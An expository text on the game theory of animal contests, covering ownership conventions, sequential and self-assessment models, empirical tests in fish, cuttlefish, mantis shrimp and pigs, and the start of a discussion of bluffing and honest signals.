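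Residency mattered more after the first nine days, perhaps because residents had come to value their sites more, but the males were also learning whom they could beat. Unlike in the tawny dragon experiment, they competed for their sites, and dominant males were more likely to end up in the best ones. The statistical model controlled for body mass, head size, scent and recent wins, but residents may still have differed from intruders in other ways.

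### Mice that take turns

None of these animals provides a clear example of a convention. Laboratory mice may provide one, although their rule was not based on who arrived first. In *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit*, Choe, Byun and colleagues (2017) trained mice to run to whichever arm of a two-armed maze lit up, rewarding them with up to five seconds of electrical stimulation to a reward centre in the brain.

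The researchers then put the mice in the maze in pairs. A round started when both mice had entered the central area, and a light then came on in a randomly chosen arm. The first mouse to reach that arm received the stimulation, which stopped if the other mouse followed it in.

Over 20 daily sessions, many pairs divided the maze between them. One mouse took the reward when the left arm lit up, and the other when the right arm did. Of the 38 mice, 23 kept to this rule more often than expected by chance. Pairs that followed it more closely received more stimulation in total and tended to share it more equally.

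This resembles a correlated equilibrium in which the light acts as a coin toss. When Choe and colleagues changed the maze so that a second mouse no longer stopped the reward, both mice ended nearly every round in the lit arm, so they had not just been following a habit of running to one side.

But holding back was easier in the maze than it is in a contest over territory. A mouse that arrived second could spoil its partner's reward but could not take it, so it gained nothing by entering. A mouse gave something up only when it let its partner reach the arm first.

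Pairs that worked for food showed aggression in 57% of sessions, compared with 8% for pairs that worked for brain stimulation, and dominant mice took more of the food. The food pairs were hungry, so winning may have been worth more to them. But a second mouse could not interrupt the delivery of a pellet, which removed one reason to take turns. There were also only five food pairs, compared with 19 pairs in the main experiment.

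### The intruders that nobody counts

Most animal studies record who wins a fight, whereas models of conventions predict whether an intruder will start one. Kokko and colleagues argue that this mismatch can hide respect for ownership, because an intruder that respects owners leaves without fighting.

A 1994 study by Turner on fighting tactics in a cichlid fish left out all encounters in which the intruder retreated without a fight, which were 95% of the total. Suppose that intruders leave at once in 950 of 1,000 encounters, and that the other 50 lead to fights, of which owners win 25. Results from the fights alone would suggest that ownership made no difference, even though owners kept their sites in 975 encounters.

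The record of fights can also make it look as if intruders respect ownership when they don't. If Grafen's desperate intruders challenge every owner and usually lose, residents win most fights. Kokko and colleagues interpret Kemp and Wiklund's butterfly contests this way because the contests always began immediately. In their view, strong males had accumulated as owners, but intruders were just as willing to fight.

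Kokko and colleagues do not accept that this rules out conventions in general. Researchers who look closely nearly always find some difference between owners and intruders, but that does not show that the difference caused the intruder to leave. In their population-feedback model, differences in strength mostly reinforce a respect for owners that would have evolved anyway. Leimar and McNamara, by contrast, conclude that owners probably win mainly because they are stronger or more motivated.

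Counting early departures alone would not settle this disagreement, since an intruder may leave because the owner looks stronger or, as Grafen suggested, because it was only looking for a vacancy. The hummingbird study counted intrusions in which the owner did not chase the intruder, but many of the intruders may have wanted only nectar. The wall lizard study counted an encounter as a contest only if one male fled from another that displayed or attacked.

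### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would first assign residency at random, as Umbers and colleagues did, because when animals compete for territories, the stronger ones may be more likely to become residents. Both animals would then need equal experience of the site so that neither valued it more. The researcher could let two animals of similar size occupy it separately for the same number of days, without letting them meet.

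Just before the test, one of them would return to the site, and the other would arrive later, after the same handling and at the same body temperature. The researcher would then wait for any effect of winning or losing to wear off and repeat the test with the roles reversed. Kummer's experiment on baboons reversed the roles this way but did not give both males equal experience of the female.

If the animals follow a convention, the current holder should win quickly both times. If strength decides, the same animal should win both times, whether or not it is the holder. If only value matters, the two should fight for a long time because they have equal reasons to persist.

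Further tests could change one factor at a time by pairing a small owner with a large intruder, letting one animal find food or meet females at the site, or varying how long the current holder has been back. Under a convention, an owner should win as often after a few minutes back as after several hours, provided both animals can tell which one is the owner. If residents win because they come to value the site, their advantage should grow with time and with what they find there.

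The researcher would have to record every encounter, including those in which the intruder left at once. Removing the owner afterwards, as Davies did, would show whether the intruder had wanted the site. If it settles there, it probably left earlier because of the owner.

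## How fighters learn their relative strength during a contest

Differences in strength can limit fighting only if the weaker animal discovers that it is weaker before it has lost much. Sometimes it can see this at once, but closely matched animals may have to test each other. Each exchange then uses energy and risks injury but also gives both animals information about their relative strength, and each has to decide whether learning more is worth the further effort and risk.

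### A contest in rounds

Maynard Smith and Parker modelled how fighters learn their relative strength by treating a contest as a series of rounds, like a butting match between two rams. The stronger ram has the same chance of winning each round, and both rams know that chance but not which of them is stronger. Winning the contest adds 10 points to a ram's score. Losing the first round subtracts 1 point, and losing the second, third, fourth and fifth subtracts 2, 4, 8 and 16 respectively. After losing a round, a ram can leave or carry on.

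The table shows when rams leave under the stable strategies that Maynard Smith and Parker found, and the average payoff that follows from each.

| Stronger ram's chance of winning a round | When a ram leaves | Average payoff per ram |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or 100% | After losing the first round | 4.5 |
| 85–90% | After losing the second round | 3.5 |
| 70–80% | After losing the third round | 1.5 |
| 50% | 28% leave at their first loss, 72% stay until they lose the fourth round | 0.3 |

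If the stronger ram wins every round, the first round shows which ram is stronger, and the loser has no reason to fight a second. If the stronger ram wins 90% of rounds, the loser of the first is probably the weaker one, but it still has an 18% chance of winning the second (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Its opponent will leave if it loses that round, so carrying on yields 0.18 × 10 − 0.82 × 2 = 0.16 on average, just enough to be worthwhile. At 95%, the chance of winning the second round falls to 9.5%, and carrying on would lose 0.86 on average.

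When each ram is equally likely to win a round, losing one doesn't help a ram predict the next. The contest is then almost a war of attrition, and the rams' combined losses are about 9.4, compared with the winner's gain of 10.

Parker and Rubenstein also studied contests in which animals can learn their roles only by competing. They found that selection favours short contests when costs are high relative to V, when contestants learn a lot about fighting ability from each round, and when they differ greatly in that ability.

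In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, each ram decides based only on the last round, which keeps the calculation simple. A ram that has lost three rounds in a row therefore behaves like one that won the first two and lost the third. An animal that remembered the whole contest could judge its chances better.

### The sequential assessment model

In 1983, Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published a model in which contestants use everything they have learned since the contest began. It has five parts:

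- **Relative strength.** One contestant is stronger than the other by an amount θ, which neither knows. From the weaker one's side, the difference is −θ.
- **Samples.** In each round, each contestant observes the difference from its own side, plus a random error.
- **Running estimate.** Each contestant averages its samples so far. Leimar and McNamara compare this to estimating a mean in statistics.
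- **Cost.** Every round costs both contestants something, and generally costs the weaker one more.
- **Giving-up threshold.** A contestant leaves when its average falls below a threshold S(n), which depends on the number of samples, n.

The threshold for giving up starts well below zero and rises as the animal gathers samples. After one round, a slightly negative average is weak evidence, and an animal that left because of it would often abandon a resource it could have won. After many rounds, the same average is good evidence that the animal is weaker and will only lose more by staying.

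The larger the errors, the more rounds it takes for the average to become reliable. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average after n rounds is 1/√n, which is 0.5 after 4 rounds and 0.25 after 16. The table shows how often the stronger animal's average would be negative, wrongly indicating that it was weaker.

| Rounds | Standard error | Wrong when θ = 1 | Wrong when θ = 0.5 |
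|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 16 | 0.25 | Under 0.01% | 2.3% |

When the difference in strength between two fighters is half as large, they need four times as many rounds to detect it with the same certainty. For example, a difference of 1 is as clear after 4 rounds as a difference of 0.5 is after 16.

The weaker animal usually leaves first because the average of its samples settles around −θ while the threshold for leaving rises to that level. The stronger animal's average settles around +θ, above the threshold. But a run of misleading early samples can push the stronger animal's average below the threshold, and it then leaves without learning that it was stronger.

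In *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, Franz, van der Post and colleagues (2011) used a simpler rule. Each contestant adds up its evidence of being weaker and leaves when the total exceeds a fixed amount, T. After n rounds, this means leaving when the average evidence per round exceeds T/n. If T is 2, the average must exceed 2 after one round, but only 0.5 after 4 rounds and 0.125 after 16.

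An animal that follows this rule doesn't know in advance how closely matched it and its opponent are, so it can't demand more evidence when the match is close. When θ falls from 1 to 0.5, the weaker animal's evidence builds up half as fast, so the contest lasts roughly twice as long rather than four times as long. Mistakes also become more common, and the upper bound on the stronger animal's chance of wrongly giving up, exp(−2θT), rises from about 2% to about 14%.

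### What the model predicts

Contests should last longest between equally strong animals. Neither animal's average estimate of relative strength moves far from zero, so the contest goes on until chance errors in those estimates make one of them leave. Assessment therefore prevents much fighting between clearly unequal contestants but little between closely matched ones.

Contests should also begin with less harmful behaviour and escalate only if it doesn't settle them. Suppose a display lowers an animal's fitness by 0.1 and gives a sample with an error of 1, while a pushing match lowers it by 1 and gives a sample with an error of 0.25. If θ is 2, a single display misleads the animals about which is stronger only 2.3% of the time, so pushing would be a waste. If θ is 0.5, they would need 16 displays to be equally sure, which would lower fitness by 1.6, while one pushing match would make them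 as sure and lower it by only 1. Since they don't know θ at the start, it makes sense to display first and push only if the result is still unclear.

Red deer stags seem to follow this order. Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* describes rivals roaring at each other and strutting side by side in "parallel walks", which may settle the contest before they lock antlers. Displays can settle a contest this way only if a weak stag can't fake a strong stag's display. Leimar and McNamara report that contests between males of a cichlid fish, *Nannacara anomala*, also broadly fit the prediction, but that contests in some other species have no clear phases. No model has yet conclusively explained when and why contests divide into phases.

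Finally, contestants should fight harder when V is higher. As in the war of attrition, staying for another round is worthwhile if V multiplied by the chance that the opponent leaves in that round exceeds the round's cost. If that cost is 0.2, the chance must be above 5% when V is 4, but only above 2% when V is 10. An animal should therefore stay at the higher V even when it has stronger evidence that it is weaker.

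Franz and colleagues let the threshold T evolve in simulated groups for 5,000 generations, with resource values (V) between 1 and 10. Among animals that formed stable dominance relations, those competing for more valuable resources evolved to need more evidence before giving up. Their fights were longer, and the stronger animal won more often.

Learning that it is weaker doesn't help an animal that will have no later chance to breed if it loses, as with Grafen's desperate intruders. Later versions of the sequential assessment model include dangerous fighting, and researchers have fitted one to contests between male bowl and doily spiders, which are sometimes fatal.

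### Owners, intruders and unequal value

In 1984, Leimar and Enquist extended the model to contests between owners and intruders. If owners are usually stronger, an intruder has some evidence about its chances before the first round. Suppose that owners are stronger than intruders by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that sampling errors have a standard deviation of 1. This knowledge then affects the intruder's estimate as much as four samples averaging −0.5. The intruder would need four actual samples averaging +0.5 to bring its estimate back to zero.

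A strong intruder can still win, but finding out that it is strong will take longer. If owners are stronger by a large enough margin, most intruders should leave without testing them. An observer could easily mistake this for an ownership convention, although the intruders leave because owners are stronger.

Owners may also have more to gain from winning. Suppose winning is worth 5 to the owner and 3 to the intruder, and each round of fighting lowers each animal's payoff by 0.2. The owner should then stay for another round if its opponent has more than a 4% chance of leaving in that round, while the intruder should stay only if the chance is more than 6.7%. Two animals with identical evidence will therefore give up at different points, and an owner can outlast an intruder that is somewhat stronger.

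In 1987, Enquist and Leimar added the possibility that an owner knows better than an intruder what the resource is worth. The owner should then persist longer on a rich territory than on a poor one, whereas an intruder that knows only the average value of a territory can't adjust to the particular one it is contesting.

### Giving up without knowing the opponent's strength

The sequential assessment model assumes mutual assessment, in which an animal decides when to give up by comparing its own strength with its opponent's. Other models assume self-assessment, in which an animal considers only its own condition, the time and energy it has used, and any injuries it has suffered. Briffa and Elwood (2009) compare the main models in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*.

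| Model | What a contestant learns about its opponent's strength | What makes it leave |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assessment | A noisy estimate that improves with time | It is sure enough that it is weaker |
| Energetic war of attrition | Nothing | The cost of its own actions reaches its limit |
| Cumulative assessment | Nothing | The cost of its own actions plus the harm from its opponent reaches its limit |

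Payne and Pagel proposed the energetic war of attrition in 1996. In this model, a stronger animal has a higher limit, uses energy more slowly, or both, whereas animals in Maynard Smith's war of attrition choose their limits at random. Suppose that each contestant uses 1 unit of energy per round, and that the weaker one has a limit of 10 units and the stronger one a limit of 16. The weaker animal leaves after 10 rounds, and would have done so even if its opponent's limit had been 50.

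In Payne's 1998 cumulative assessment model, contestants also harm each other. For example, a weaker animal that loses 1 per round from fighting and gives up when its losses reach 10 will last 5 rounds if its opponent inflicts an extra loss of 1 per round, but only 2 rounds if its opponent inflicts 4. The loser leaves sooner against a stronger opponent because it reaches its own limit faster, not because it has learned anything about that opponent.

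The sequential and cumulative assessment models both predict that contests are shorter when the winner is stronger and longer when the loser is stronger. Contest length therefore can't distinguish the two models, but changes in intensity during a fight might. Under sequential assessment, contestants should keep a constant intensity within each phase and escalate only between phases, whereas under cumulative assessment the intensity can rise or fall within a phase.

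Self-assessment looks wasteful, because a weak animal fights to its limit in contests it was bound to lose. Briffa and Elwood suggest that some animals may lack the cognitive abilities that mutual assessment requires. Gathering information can also take effort, and in *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests*, Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap (2014) model animals that choose how much effort to put into it.

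In one model, every animal is either strong or weak, and a strong one always beats a weak one. Each animal knows its own strength and how common the two types are. It can guess its opponent's type from these frequencies alone, or spend effort to improve the guess. If the types are equally common, a guess made without effort is wrong half the time. Suppose a certain amount of effort cuts this to 25%. Repeating that effort cuts it to 12.5%, and a third round cuts it to about 6%, so each round prevents fewer mistakes than the last.

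An animal that tests an opponent's strength may also reveal its own, as each side does in a tug of war. This poses little risk to a strong animal, since a weak opponent will leave once it recognises the difference. The risk is greater for a weak animal, because a strong opponent that detects its weakness will always escalate. A weak animal may therefore do better to rely on what it knows about the population than to test its opponent.

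Leimar and McNamara acknowledge that the sequential assessment model can also be criticized for assuming that each sample directly measures the difference in strength between the contestants. In a real fight, an animal might learn mostly about its own condition or mostly about its opponent's, and theorists have not yet explored the consequences.

Researchers have not settled how much of the restraint in animal contests comes from mutual assessment. Leimar (2019) argues in *Game theory models of animal contests* that information gained during contests is a major reason why they end at lower cost. Massote and colleagues found that species with high-cost contests fit self-assessment better on average, although Leimar's argument might lead us to expect mutual assessment to be most common where fighting costs most.

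### When the same animals meet again

Animals that live in groups may compete with the same rival hundreds of times, so what they learn from one fight can help them avoid many others. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) models two animals that play a hawk-dove game 1,000 times over a resource worth 1. Two doves share the resource equally. A fight between two hawks reduces the winner's payoff by 0.1 and the loser's by 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2, depending on the version of the game.

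Hall and colleagues first assumed that both animals know how likely each is to win a fight. One strategy was stable in all three versions, and its results depend on how costly it is to lose. When losing costs only 0.2, there are three possible outcomes:

- If the stronger animal would win less than 64% of fights, the two share. Each displays as long as the other did so last time.
- If it would win between 64% and 82%, they fight at nearly every meeting. The stronger one gains more by fighting than by sharing, and the weaker one still does slightly better by fighting than by giving way.
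- If it would win more than 82%, the weaker one always gives way.

When the penalty for losing is 1.2, the weaker animal always gives way, however small the difference in strength. This is a dominance relation, in which one animal regularly takes the resource and the other retreats without a fight.

Hall and colleagues then assumed that the animals start without knowing which is stronger and can learn this only by fighting. Each updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. If an animal has won m fights and lost n, and has no other information, it estimates its chance of winning the next fight at (1 + m)/(2 + m + n).

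Suppose losing a fight carries a penalty of 1.2 and an animal gives way once it estimates its chance of winning at below one half. After a single defeat, its estimate is 1/3, so it gives way from then on, and neither animal learns anything more. If the stronger animal would win 70% of fights, it ends up subordinate in 30% of pairs because it happened to lose the first fight.

Animals can avoid this by starting out optimistic. If each behaves as though it had already won four fights, it gives way only when it has lost five more fights than it has won. The table shows the effect of this rule.

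| Stronger animal's chance of winning a fight | Average number of fights before one gives way | Chance that the stronger animal ends up subordinate | The same chance if one fight decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | Under 0.01% | 10% |
| 70% | 12 | 1.4% | 30% |
| 55% | 23 | 27% | 45% |

As in a single contest, closely matched animals take longer to learn which is stronger and make more mistakes. In the 70% case, the pair loses a total of about 16 through fighting. The resources from all their meetings are worth about 200, after the model slightly discounts later meetings, so the pair loses roughly 8% of that value to assessment.

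Hall and colleagues compared 16 learning strategies with each other and with nine simpler ones. Animals that gave way too readily did worse than other learners, and those that were slowest to give way also did worse when losing was very harmful. The most successful learners fought for a limited period and then settled into a stable relationship without fights. Simulated pairs took longer to settle when they were more evenly matched.

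However, learning can't always spread. One simple strategy is to share until the partner attacks, then fight at every later meeting. In a population that follows this strategy, a learner that attacks to test its strength starts an endless series of fights and usually does worse than if it had kept sharing.

Taking turns can also be stable. In the simulations by Franz and colleagues, animals adjusted their willingness to fight a particular rival after each meeting. When the resource was worth little, some populations evolved dominance, but in others the winner of one meeting gave way at the next. Dominance players did better than turn-takers when the two types met, because they persisted longer in fights. But turn-takers did better with each other than dominance players did among themselves, so neither strategy could spread where the other was common. When the resource was more valuable, only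 dominance evolved.

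## Testing whether animals assess their opponents

If contestants compare their strength, evenly matched fights should last longest, but the same pattern would appear if they knew nothing about their opponents. For years, biologists found this pattern in virtually every species they studied, and many concluded that all animals can judge a rival.

Suppose body sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and each animal gives up after as many minutes as its size, whoever it is fighting. The smaller animal always leaves first, so its size sets the length of the contest. If two animals differ by 8, the smaller one must be between 0 and 2, and the contest lasts 1 minute on average. If they differ by 2, the smaller one can be anywhere between 0 and 8, and the contest lasts 4 minutes on average. Across random pairs, the correlation between size difference and contest length is −0.5, even though no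 animal has assessed its opponent.

Taylor and Elwood (2003) concluded in *The mismeasure of animal contests* that many reported effects of size difference might really be effects of the loser's size. Elwood had already found such a case in 1990 in amphipods, small shrimp-like animals whose males try to pull females out of each other's grasp. Heavier losers held out much longer, but the winner's weight made no difference. Arnott and Elwood recall in *Scientific American* that most biologists dismissed the result as an aberration.

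Animals that appear to assess each other may also not be doing so. In fights between males of the orb-weaving spider *Metellina mengei*, the winner's size has no effect on how long the contest lasts, even though the males pause during fights and stretch out their long front legs as if to compare them.

### Separating the loser's size from the winner's

Taylor and Elwood's remedy was to examine the loser's size and the winner's size separately. A researcher can do this by estimating the equation

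contest length = a + b × (loser's size) + c × (winner's size).

In the example above, b is 1 and c is 0, because only the loser's size matters. If contests instead became a minute shorter for each unit of size difference between the animals, b would be 1 and c would be −1.

The equation has to include both the winner's size and the loser's size. In random pairs, large winners tend to have larger opponents than small winners do. In the example, the winner's size considered alone therefore has a correlation of +0.5 with contest length, even though it has no effect on it.

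This method changed the interpretation of fights between stalk-eyed flies. Researchers first analysed the difference in size between opponents and concluded that males compare their eyestalks. When the same data were reanalysed using each male's size separately, only the loser's size affected how long fights lasted.

Finding that contests are shorter when the winner is larger does not prove mutual assessment, because cumulative assessment predicts the same effect. Briffa and Elwood list shore crabs, house crickets, a jumping spider and a killifish as species in which contests were longer with larger losers and shorter with larger winners. They doubt that any of the four relies purely on mutual assessment, because other details of the fights are inconsistent with it.

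Researchers can separate the two explanations by pairing animals of equal size and comparing small pairs with large ones. The table shows what each model usually predicts.

| Model | Larger loser | Larger winner | Larger animals in an equal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic war of attrition | Longer contest | No effect | Longer contest |
| Cumulative assessment | Longer contest | Shorter contest | Longer contest |
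| Sequential assessment | Longer contest | Shorter contest | No effect |

Fawcett and Mowles argued in 2013 that cumulative assessment also predicts no effect in equal pairs, so the last column is less reliable than it looks. Suppose that two small animals each give up after losing 10 units and lose 2 per round, so they fight for 5 rounds. Two larger animals that each give up after losing 20 units would fight for 10 rounds at the same rate. But if they also hit twice as hard, each loses 4 units per round, and they too stop after 5 rounds.

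Palaoro and Briffa (2017), in *Weaponry and defenses in fighting animals*, modelled pairs of equal opponents whose abilities to injure and to withstand injury do not grow in proportion to body size. Contests could become longer as body size increased up to a point, then shorter. A straight-line regression could miss this pattern entirely.

Researchers therefore also check whether a fight escalates steadily, as sequential assessment predicts. In fallow deer, however, males jump and clash head-on less often as a fight goes on. Briffa and Elwood consider this compatible with self-assessment but not with mutual assessment.

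Some of these criteria are uncertain, including whether opponents should match each other's behaviour. Briffa and Elwood write that sequential assessment predicts matching, but the table of predictions in the same paper lists the opposite.

### Early support from fish and spiders

The first tests of the sequential assessment model came before these criticisms. Enquist and Jakobsson (1986), in *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, staged fights between cichlid fish that differed clearly in weight. Fights between fish closer in weight lasted longer and were more likely to escalate from tail beating to mouth wrestling. The difference in weight also predicted the winner very well.

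Another experiment, *Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests*, used pairs in which the heavier fish weighed between 1.02 and 4.86 times as much as the lighter one. Contests went through lateral display, biting, mouth wrestling and circling, in that order. More unequal pairs had shorter contests because they stopped at an earlier phase. Any phase that the fish completed took about as long in unequal pairs as in equal ones.

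The sequential assessment model predicts the fixed order of the phases and the steady length of each. The effects of weight difference are weaker evidence for the model, because a heavier loser might last longer, and so reach the wrestling stage more often, without knowing anything about its opponent.

Bowl and doily spiders allowed a more quantitative test because V is unusually easy to estimate. Austad explains in *Competitive Mate Foraging in the Bowl and Doily Spider* that males rarely if ever eat, so a female's eggs are the only resource that matters much to them. Austad sterilised some males with X-rays and mated females twice, showing that the first male fertilises essentially all of the eggs, even if a second replaces him immediately. A female is therefore worth far more to a male before she mates than afterwards. Researchers later fitted a version of the sequential assessment model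 to these males' fights. A good fit shows that the model can account for the fights, but not that a cumulative assessment model would fit them less well.

### Cuttlefish and mantis shrimp

Later studies tested several models at once. In *Giant Australian cuttlefish use mutual assessment to resolve male-male contests*, Schnell, Smith and colleagues (2015) paired 22 males with opponents of similar size and with opponents at least 20% longer or shorter. A clear partition kept the rivals apart, and they settled contests by visual display. The researchers recorded 75 contests in 21 trials.

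Larger males were more likely to win. How long males persisted depended on the size difference between opponents, not on either male's size alone, as sequential assessment predicts. Schnell and colleagues rejected the energetic war of attrition because winners and losers did not match each other's behaviour, but the matching criterion is disputed. They rejected cumulative assessment because escalation was unrelated to a contest's outcome or length. However, a partition kept the males from injuring each other, so this is weak evidence about natural fights, which can escalate to pushing and grappling.

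A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers interrupted contests among 12 other males by showing one of the rivals a female, then timed how long he took to resume. Larger males resumed sooner, but males with larger opponents took longer. A male that knew only his own condition would have no reason to hesitate longer when facing a larger rival, and the partition rules out injury as an explanation.

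Mantis shrimp strike hard enough to injure each other. In *Mutual assessment during ritualized fighting in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)*, Green and Patek (2018) staged contests over burrows, using 35 randomly matched pairs and 29 pairs with similar body lengths. In the random pairs, contests lasted longer when the loser was heavier, especially if the loser was the resident, and were shorter when the winner was heavier. This ruled out pure self-assessment, although weight and residency together explained only about a fifth of the variation in contest length.

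In the pairs of similar length, heavier animals did not fight for detectably longer. Because of Fawcett and Mowles's objection, Green and Patek did not rely on this result. A sample of 29 contests could also have missed a moderate effect. Green and Patek also recorded which behaviour followed which, and compared the sequences with 10,000 random reshufflings.

The contests moved from approaching to displaying and then to sparring, in which one animal strikes the other's armoured tail plate. Once contestants began sparring, they rarely returned to displays. This one-way progression fits sequential assessment better than cumulative assessment. Sparring made up 64% of recorded behaviour in the pairs of similar length, but only 38% in the random pairs. Green and Patek saw no obvious injuries from these strikes, though in two contests the winner stabbed a retreating loser.

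### Does the cost of fighting predict the strategy?

Mutual assessment should be most useful where fighting is most harmful, because an animal that always fights to its own limit will accumulate more injuries over its life. Massote and colleagues tested this idea in a 2025 meta-analysis of 40 pairs of effect sizes from 36 species. In each pair, one effect size was the correlation between contest length and the loser's strength, and the other was the correlation between contest length and the winner's.

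The researchers included only traits that affected who won, and they left out experiments that had matched opponents for those traits. They interpreted the correlations as follows:

- A positive correlation for losers and none for winners indicated self-assessment.
- A positive correlation for losers and a negative one for winners indicated either mutual or cumulative assessment. To count as mutual assessment, contests also had to escalate from one phase to the next, with the costlier behaviour mainly between similar rivals. Cumulative assessment counted as a form of self-assessment.

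The lifetime costs of fighting are unknown for most species, so Massote and colleagues used the rivals' use of weapons as a substitute measure. They classed contests as high-cost if rivals used weapons in physical contact, and as low-cost if they fought without weapons or never touched.

| | High-cost contests (22 species) | Low-cost contests (14 species) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with loser's strength | Positive | Not clearly different from zero |
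| Average correlation with winner's strength | Not clearly different from zero | Not clearly different from zero |
| Species that escalated between phases | 91% | 71% |

The result was the opposite of the prediction. Species with high-cost contests fitted self-assessment on average. Among the 14 low-cost species, five seemed to use self-assessment and five mutual assessment, while four fitted neither.

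Massote and colleagues conclude that the cost of fighting does not seem to determine how animals decide when to leave. They suggest that both the cost and the way animals decide depend on how much reproductive success is at stake. In some fig wasps, losing males rarely reproduce, and males often kill each other with their enlarged jaws. Like Grafen's desperate intruders, such males have little reason to leave. A male damselfly that loses a territory can find another or try to mate in some other way, so it has more reason to leave a stronger rival. Some damselflies do seem to assess their opponents.

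This explanation is plausible but untested, because biologists lack suitable data on how many offspring winners and losers have in species that use different strategies. Massote and colleagues offer two other explanations. Animals may be unable to gather information while grappling, or those with larger weapons may also be better at withstanding attacks.

The evidence for self-assessment in armed species is weaker than it appears from the averages. An average near zero for winners could come from a mixture of species, some with negative correlations and others with positive ones. In addition, pure self-assessment in random pairs should produce a positive correlation when the analysis includes only the winner's size. At least some of the correlations in the meta-analysis were of this kind, so a zero might hide some influence of the winner's strength.

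The results also varied greatly. Sampling error accounted for only about 13% of the variation, and neither species nor evolutionary relationships explained the rest. The presence of weapons is also only a rough guide to how much fighting harms an animal over its life, since an armed animal that rarely escalates may suffer less than an unarmed one that fights every day.

### Why one label per species may not work

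An animal may change its strategy during a contest. Mangrove killifish display before they attack, and the smaller fish is more likely to back down at this stage the larger its opponent is. Once they start fighting, they seem to learn nothing more about each other. A regression on the total length of the contest would blend the two stages. Massote and colleagues cite other evidence of the same switch in species that begin with displays and later use weapons.

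The two sides can also differ in how much they learn about each other. A hermit crab that wants another's shell grabs that shell and repeatedly knocks its own against it. The defender's decision to give up depends on how the attacker knocks, but the attacker seems to learn little or nothing about the defender.

Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019), in *Further mismeasures of animal contests*, argue that assessment strategies belong to individuals rather than species, and can change with the opponent or the situation. They place mutual assessment at the midpoint of a spectrum from using information only about oneself to using information only about the opponent. The regression equation would show an effect of only the loser's size at the first extreme and only the winner's size at the second.

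If individuals differ, a single regression across many pairs can show only an average. In their reply to commentators, *The point of the triangle and utility of repeated measures*, Chapin and colleagues therefore defended observing the same individuals repeatedly. Parker (2019), one of the commentators, noted in *So we all choose our own assessment rules?* that four variables may matter in a contest, each side's RHP and the value each side places on the resource. Regressions on size alone leave out the two values, so if larger animals also tend to value the resource more, an effect of motivation will look like an effect of strength.

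Another objection is that mutual assessment may require more cognitive ability than self-assessment. Arnott and Elwood see tentative support for this in sea anemones, which have only a simple nerve net and seem to use self-assessment, and cuttlefish, which use mutual assessment. But Schnell and colleagues report that Elwood and Arnott in 2012, and Fawcett and Mowles in 2013, argued that mutual assessment could be simple, because each sample in the original sequential assessment model already measures the difference in strength. For instance, an animal in a pushing match could leave once its opponent had pushed it back often enough, without separately judging how strong either of them was.

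Even careful studies often fail to distinguish the models. Rink, Altwegg and colleagues (2019) studied males that use enlarged hind legs to fight over females. They found mixed support for self-assessment and mutual assessment, and noted that such inconclusive results are not unusual. Boisseau and Emlen (2025), in *Exaggerated male hindlegs function as pure weapons*, reached a clearer conclusion about *Eurycantha calcarata*, a stick insect that also fights with its hind legs. Its males probably use mutual assessment, but they seem to judge rivals by touch and chemical cues and save their legs for rare escalated fights. A researcher who measured only leg size and contest length could easily have missed this.

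Haluts and Jordan (2022) argue that contest studies rarely provide more than anecdotal evidence for or against any class of models. They propose tracking how contestants move. Their model treats each animal as if its rival exerted a force on it, attracting or repelling it depending on the distance between them. Researchers can estimate these forces from recorded movements. This approach would use the whole course of a contest instead of only its length and outcome. So far, however, they have demonstrated the general method on simulated contests and applied a related model to one system of spiders.

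### How much fighting assessment saves

The models predict how many more offspring animals have when they assess their opponents, but none of these studies measured that gain. The shorter length of unequal contests cannot be used to estimate it, because unequal contests are also shorter when animals assess only their own strength. Sparring made up a smaller share of the mantis shrimp's recorded behaviour in random pairs than in pairs of similar body length, but this does not show how much harm the animals avoided.

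A direct measurement would compare similar animals with and without information about their opponents. The closest research is on domestic pigs, which fight intensely when farmers put unfamiliar animals together. *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies* tested whether pigs need to have fought before they can assess opponents. Arnott and Elwood report that pigs use mutual assessment but need earlier contests to do it well.

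Arnott and his colleagues then let some piglets mix with another litter before weaning. These pigs later had shorter contests with unfamiliar opponents than pigs without that experience. Arnott and Elwood attribute this to better general social skills, and judging an opponent's strength may be only one of those skills.

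## What keeps signals of strength honest

An animal that leaves because its rival looks or sounds stronger avoids a fight it would probably lose. But if a display of strength makes rivals leave, weak animals gain by faking it. If every weak animal did so, the display would no longer separate the strong from the weak, and rivals would do better to ignore it. *Honest Signaling* (Hurd, 2010) describes how this problem emerged in the 1970s. Until then, biologists had assumed that animals broadcast their state because both sides benefit.

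### A model of bluff

Maynard Smith and Parker define bluff as a feature, such as a mane, that makes an animal look stronger without making it fight better. In their model, the larger animal wins any fight, and animals compare sizes by eye. They escalate against opponents that look smaller, display to those that look larger, and escalate with probability V/C against those that look equal.

A mutant then appears that looks one size larger than it is but still acts on its true size. The table gives average payoffs for V = 4 and C = 10, assuming that the mutant uses no extra resources to look larger.

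| Opponent's true size | Honest animal | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 4 | 4 |
| Equal | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Larger | 0 | 1.2 |

An opponent of equal size mistakes the bluffer for a larger animal and never escalates. A larger opponent mistakes it for an equal and, 60% of the time, displays without escalating, which gives the bluffer an even chance of winning. The bluffer never has to fight, because any opponent it is willing to attack retreats. Bluffing therefore always invades when C exceeds V, and it is stable once every animal bluffs.

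A bluffer that acted on its apparent size would do worse against larger opponents, because it would sometimes attack them. If equals never met, this kind of bluffer could invade only if C were more than about 2.4 times V.

Animals that can see through a bluff do not always do better. Suppose bluffing is widespread and most animals respond to apparent size. A mutant that detects true size gains when it and its opponent look equal but are not, because it attacks weaker opponents and avoids fighting stronger ones. It does worse than other animals when it and its opponent look different but are equally strong. If the mutant looks larger, it escalates only part of the time and so misses some easy wins. If it looks smaller, it sometimes attacks an opponent that is certain to fight back.

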